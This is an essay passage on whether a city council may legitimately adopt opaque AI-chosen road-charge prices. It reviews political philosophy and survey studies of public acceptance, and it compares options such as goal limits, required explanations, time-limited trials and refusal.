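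Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss who should choose the values of AI systems and ask whether rule by those who know best is wrong in itself. They find it more promising to object that such rule coerces people illegitimately than that it gives some people illegitimate authority over others. But the coercion objection works only if a democratic process could justify the coercion and expert rule could not. The council would be coercing drivers, since it would fine those who didn't pay. It is less clear that a vote justifies the fines when voters don't understand what they are voting for.

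Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects to any arrangement that expects citizens to defer blindly, even to people who would decide well. Her practical reason is that policies tend to fail if the people who must live by them haven't been persuaded. One reply is that nobody can deliberate about everything, and citizens already leave limits on lead in drinking water to specialists. Lafont can accept this, because such deference isn't blind as long as citizens can challenge the limits and make somebody justify them. Citizens who challenged the 2,016 prices would get the record of the checks, but no explanation of why the prices work.

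*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) extends Estlund's worry from experts to algorithms. Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He thinks results matter too, since a respectful procedure can lead to terrible decisions. But if only results mattered, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate.

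Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software has each item stored wherever there is space. The workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks that when a government uses a system to coerce people, they must be able to examine the factors that produce its results, not just know its purpose as the warehouse workers do. By that standard, "these prices reduce delays the most" is not a sufficient reason.

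Danaher also doubts the obvious remedies. Human reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if only a few can, everyone else has to defer to a new elite. If each citizen had an AI assistant, they might just defer to the assistant instead. He still doesn't want to block such systems altogether, because they can catch tax evaders and might be less biased than officials. But he is pessimistic about getting these benefits without losing understanding.

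### What an explanation has to include

Lazar's (2022) *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* sets a standard the council is more likely to meet. He argues that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those in power have a right to that power and are using it properly. In his example, a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick something up, the order carries no authority because nobody can establish that the constable has any.

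Lazar wants governments to be able to explain which rules they applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have changed the result, and who was responsible. They owe this explanation to the whole political community, not just to the person affected. It doesn't require a technical account of how an AI model works, so the council could supply nearly all of it for the 2,016 prices.

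Lazar also demands understanding, which is harder to satisfy. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope, and happens to do well, is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks the same is true of a community that relies on opaque models. But the prices have passed tests and don't depend on luck as the horoscope does, so a closer comparison might be a driver who follows a navigation app that has proved reliable. If the driver chose the destination, few people would say that they had lost control of the journey.

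Some recent work is stricter. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on software for public deliberation, calls an AI mediator "unsuitable for a binding process regardless of measured quality" if nobody can reconstruct its reasoning. It compares such a system to an accurate vote count that nobody can audit. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against replacing votes with even a very sophisticated AI process, partly because the rules of collective decisions must be evident to everyone.

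The comparison with vote counting partly supports the other side. Paper-ballot audits show that people need to be able to check an election's count but don't need to understand the software that produced it. Voters have also agreed beforehand that the candidate with the most votes wins. The council would be in a similar position if residents had first agreed on what the prices were meant to achieve.

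### Medicines and interest rates

The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended the view that only results can justify a form of government. On this view, if the 2,016 prices are the best, rejecting them because nobody can explain them makes residents worse off with no benefit. People already accept this reasoning in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and few patients would choose a worse drug because someone could explain how it worked.

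Lazar replies that medicine has three features that government often lacks. Researchers can measure a drug's effects in randomised trials, patients have good grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. The road charge's effects are fairly easy to measure, because the council can count cars and switch the charge on and off. But commuters who lose money and residents who gain quieter streets want different outcomes. And unlike a patient, who can refuse a drug, a driver can avoid the charge only by giving up the trip.

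Economic models are a weaker precedent. The Bank of England uses models to help set interest rates, and few citizens could follow them, but its economists can explain them, and the people who set the rates publish minutes and answer questions in Parliament. Citizens who accept those decisions are relying on somebody else's understanding, whereas nobody understands the 2,016 prices.

A defender of results could also reject Lazar's requirement that citizens be able to tell whether their government is legitimate. People can be healthy without knowing it, and perhaps a government can be legitimate without its citizens being able to tell. Even if that is right, citizens need some way to tell good government from bad, because bad governments also claim good results.

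### How people rate decisions made with AI

Survey experiments on what people accept have found a fairly stable pattern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an early experiment from Germany, published by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich in 2020. They asked 572 volunteers, who were not a representative sample, to read about the European Union's budget. All the participants saw the same budget, but in one version politicians decided it, in another an AI decided it alone, and in a third politicians approved an AI's proposals.

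On five-point scales, people rated decisions by the AI alone about 0.5 points lower than decisions by politicians on whether citizens had a say, and about 0.35 points lower on the fairness of the process. They also liked the budget itself less, by about 0.35 points, although it was identical. When politicians approved the AI's proposals, only the rating of citizens' say was clearly lower, by about 0.26 points.

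*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) found much the same with 1,205 Germans and a decision about where to build wind turbines. Either an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and officials gave final approval. Participants rated citizens' say in the decision 0.23 points lower when the AI proposed the sites. Their ratings of the process, its likely results and the decision did not detectably differ. The comparison may be unfair to AI, because few places have a citizens' council for such decisions. The answers date from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

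Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how 1,198 people in the United Kingdom reacted to AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Compared with describing officials doing the work, describing AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also raised people's sense that they were losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description added that the AI was hard to understand, challenge or give up, that sense rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. With each of these additions, about two-thirds of people wanted less AI in government.

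Those three problems closely match complaints the commuter might make. But Wuttke and colleagues did not test a warning about the faults of human officials, who can also be hard to understand or challenge. Some of the effect may come from reading a warning, not from anything specific to AI.

People seem most comfortable with AI as an adviser. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions*, which reports three British studies, found that people want AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI, found that people prefer AI that helps them judge for themselves to AI that decides for them. People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which over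 60% of people would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. Yet a Japanese candidate who ran as "AI Mayor" in 2022 got only 516 votes.

### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

Lünich and Starke (2026), who review such surveys, treat legitimacy as a sociological matter, so they study what people perceive. The philosophers above ask whether those perceptions are correct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) connects the two by arguing that even accurate outcomes look arbitrary to people who can't tell why a system acted. This is a good reason to explain decisions, but people can be wrong in either direction about whether a decision is arbitrary.

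Acceptance can depend on what people have read. In the British experiment, one extra paragraph turned a gain in trust into a loss, so a council that surveyed residents before telling them about the problems would get a misleadingly favourable answer. A majority may also accept a policy because somebody else pays for it. If 80% of residents approve of the 2,016 prices and most of the cost falls on the other 20%, their approval doesn't show that the council is treating that minority properly.

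Organisers can also make people more willing to accept a decision without changing it. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, reports a randomised experiment with 181 people, who all encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other participants' experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, rated the decisions as more legitimate than the others did. This may be a good response, since they had learned why others disagreed with them. But a similar display could also make people more willing to accept a bad decision, as could an AI that persuades people better than professional debaters do.

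### Four ways to decide

The council could still use the AI's work without pretending to understand it. The table shows how fully four approaches would address the commuter's complaints.

| Approach | Reasons the commuter gets | What the commuter can contest | What councillors answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and limits, and let the AI find the prices | Why the goal matters, but not why the bridge costs £4.10 | The goal, the limits and any price that breaks them | The goal and the limits |
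| Require an explanation | Why the bridge costs more than other routes | The explanation and the prices | The whole policy |
| Run a trial with an end date | Why the prices are worth trying | Whether to renew them | Starting and renewing the trial |
| Refuse the prices | Why the council prefers a policy it can explain | The refusal | The delays that continue |

**Goals and limits.** Councillors could decide that the charge should reduce delays, that no trip should cost more than £5, and that poorer drivers should pay no more than 1% of their income. The AI would then search for the best prices within those limits. It could also show the effect of each limit, for example that a £3 cap would make the fall in delays two points smaller. Citizens would still choose the goal, like the destination in the navigation example.

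But people can seldom write down everything they care about. For example, the best prices under these limits might send traffic past a school just outside the zone. People also often discover what they want only while arguing about how to get it, so the council should expect to revise its goals after seeing what the AI proposes.

**An explanation, even at some cost.** The council could ask for the best set of prices that a councillor could explain at a public meeting. This might be four prices, with drivers paying more on busy roads and at busy times because they delay more people. Suppose the 2,016 prices would bring the city a net benefit of £4 million a year and the four prices £3.4 million. In a city of 300,000 people, choosing the four prices would cost £2 per person a year, which many would consider cheap. If each estimate could be wrong by £1 million, the four prices may bring as much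 benefit as the 2,016.

The explanation has to describe how the AI actually chose the prices, because an AI can give a plausible explanation for prices it chose in some other way. The clerk can test the explanation by using it to predict how the prices should change if one bridge closed, and then comparing the prediction with the AI's new prices. If the explanation predicts the changes badly, the council shouldn't repeat it to residents.

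The council could adopt the 2,016 prices as a six-month trial that lapses unless renewed. Residents would see how the prices affect their own streets and have a fixed date on which to object, but the prices would be no easier to understand.

The council would also need to remain able to go back. Wuttke and colleagues warn that governments may lose their own expertise as they hand work to AI. If the city dismisses its traffic planners in the second month, it would struggle to go back when the end date arrives. The city should keep them on and have them prepare a simpler set of prices that it could switch to at once.

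The council could refuse any policy that nobody can explain. This seems excessive for a charge of a few pounds if the council has set limits and can end the charge after six months. Refusal also harms people, such as patients in ambulances stuck in traffic. But if an AI recommended taking a child from its parents and nobody could say why, a good statistical record would not be enough. The parents would need reasons they could dispute, and a later vote could not undo the years of separation.
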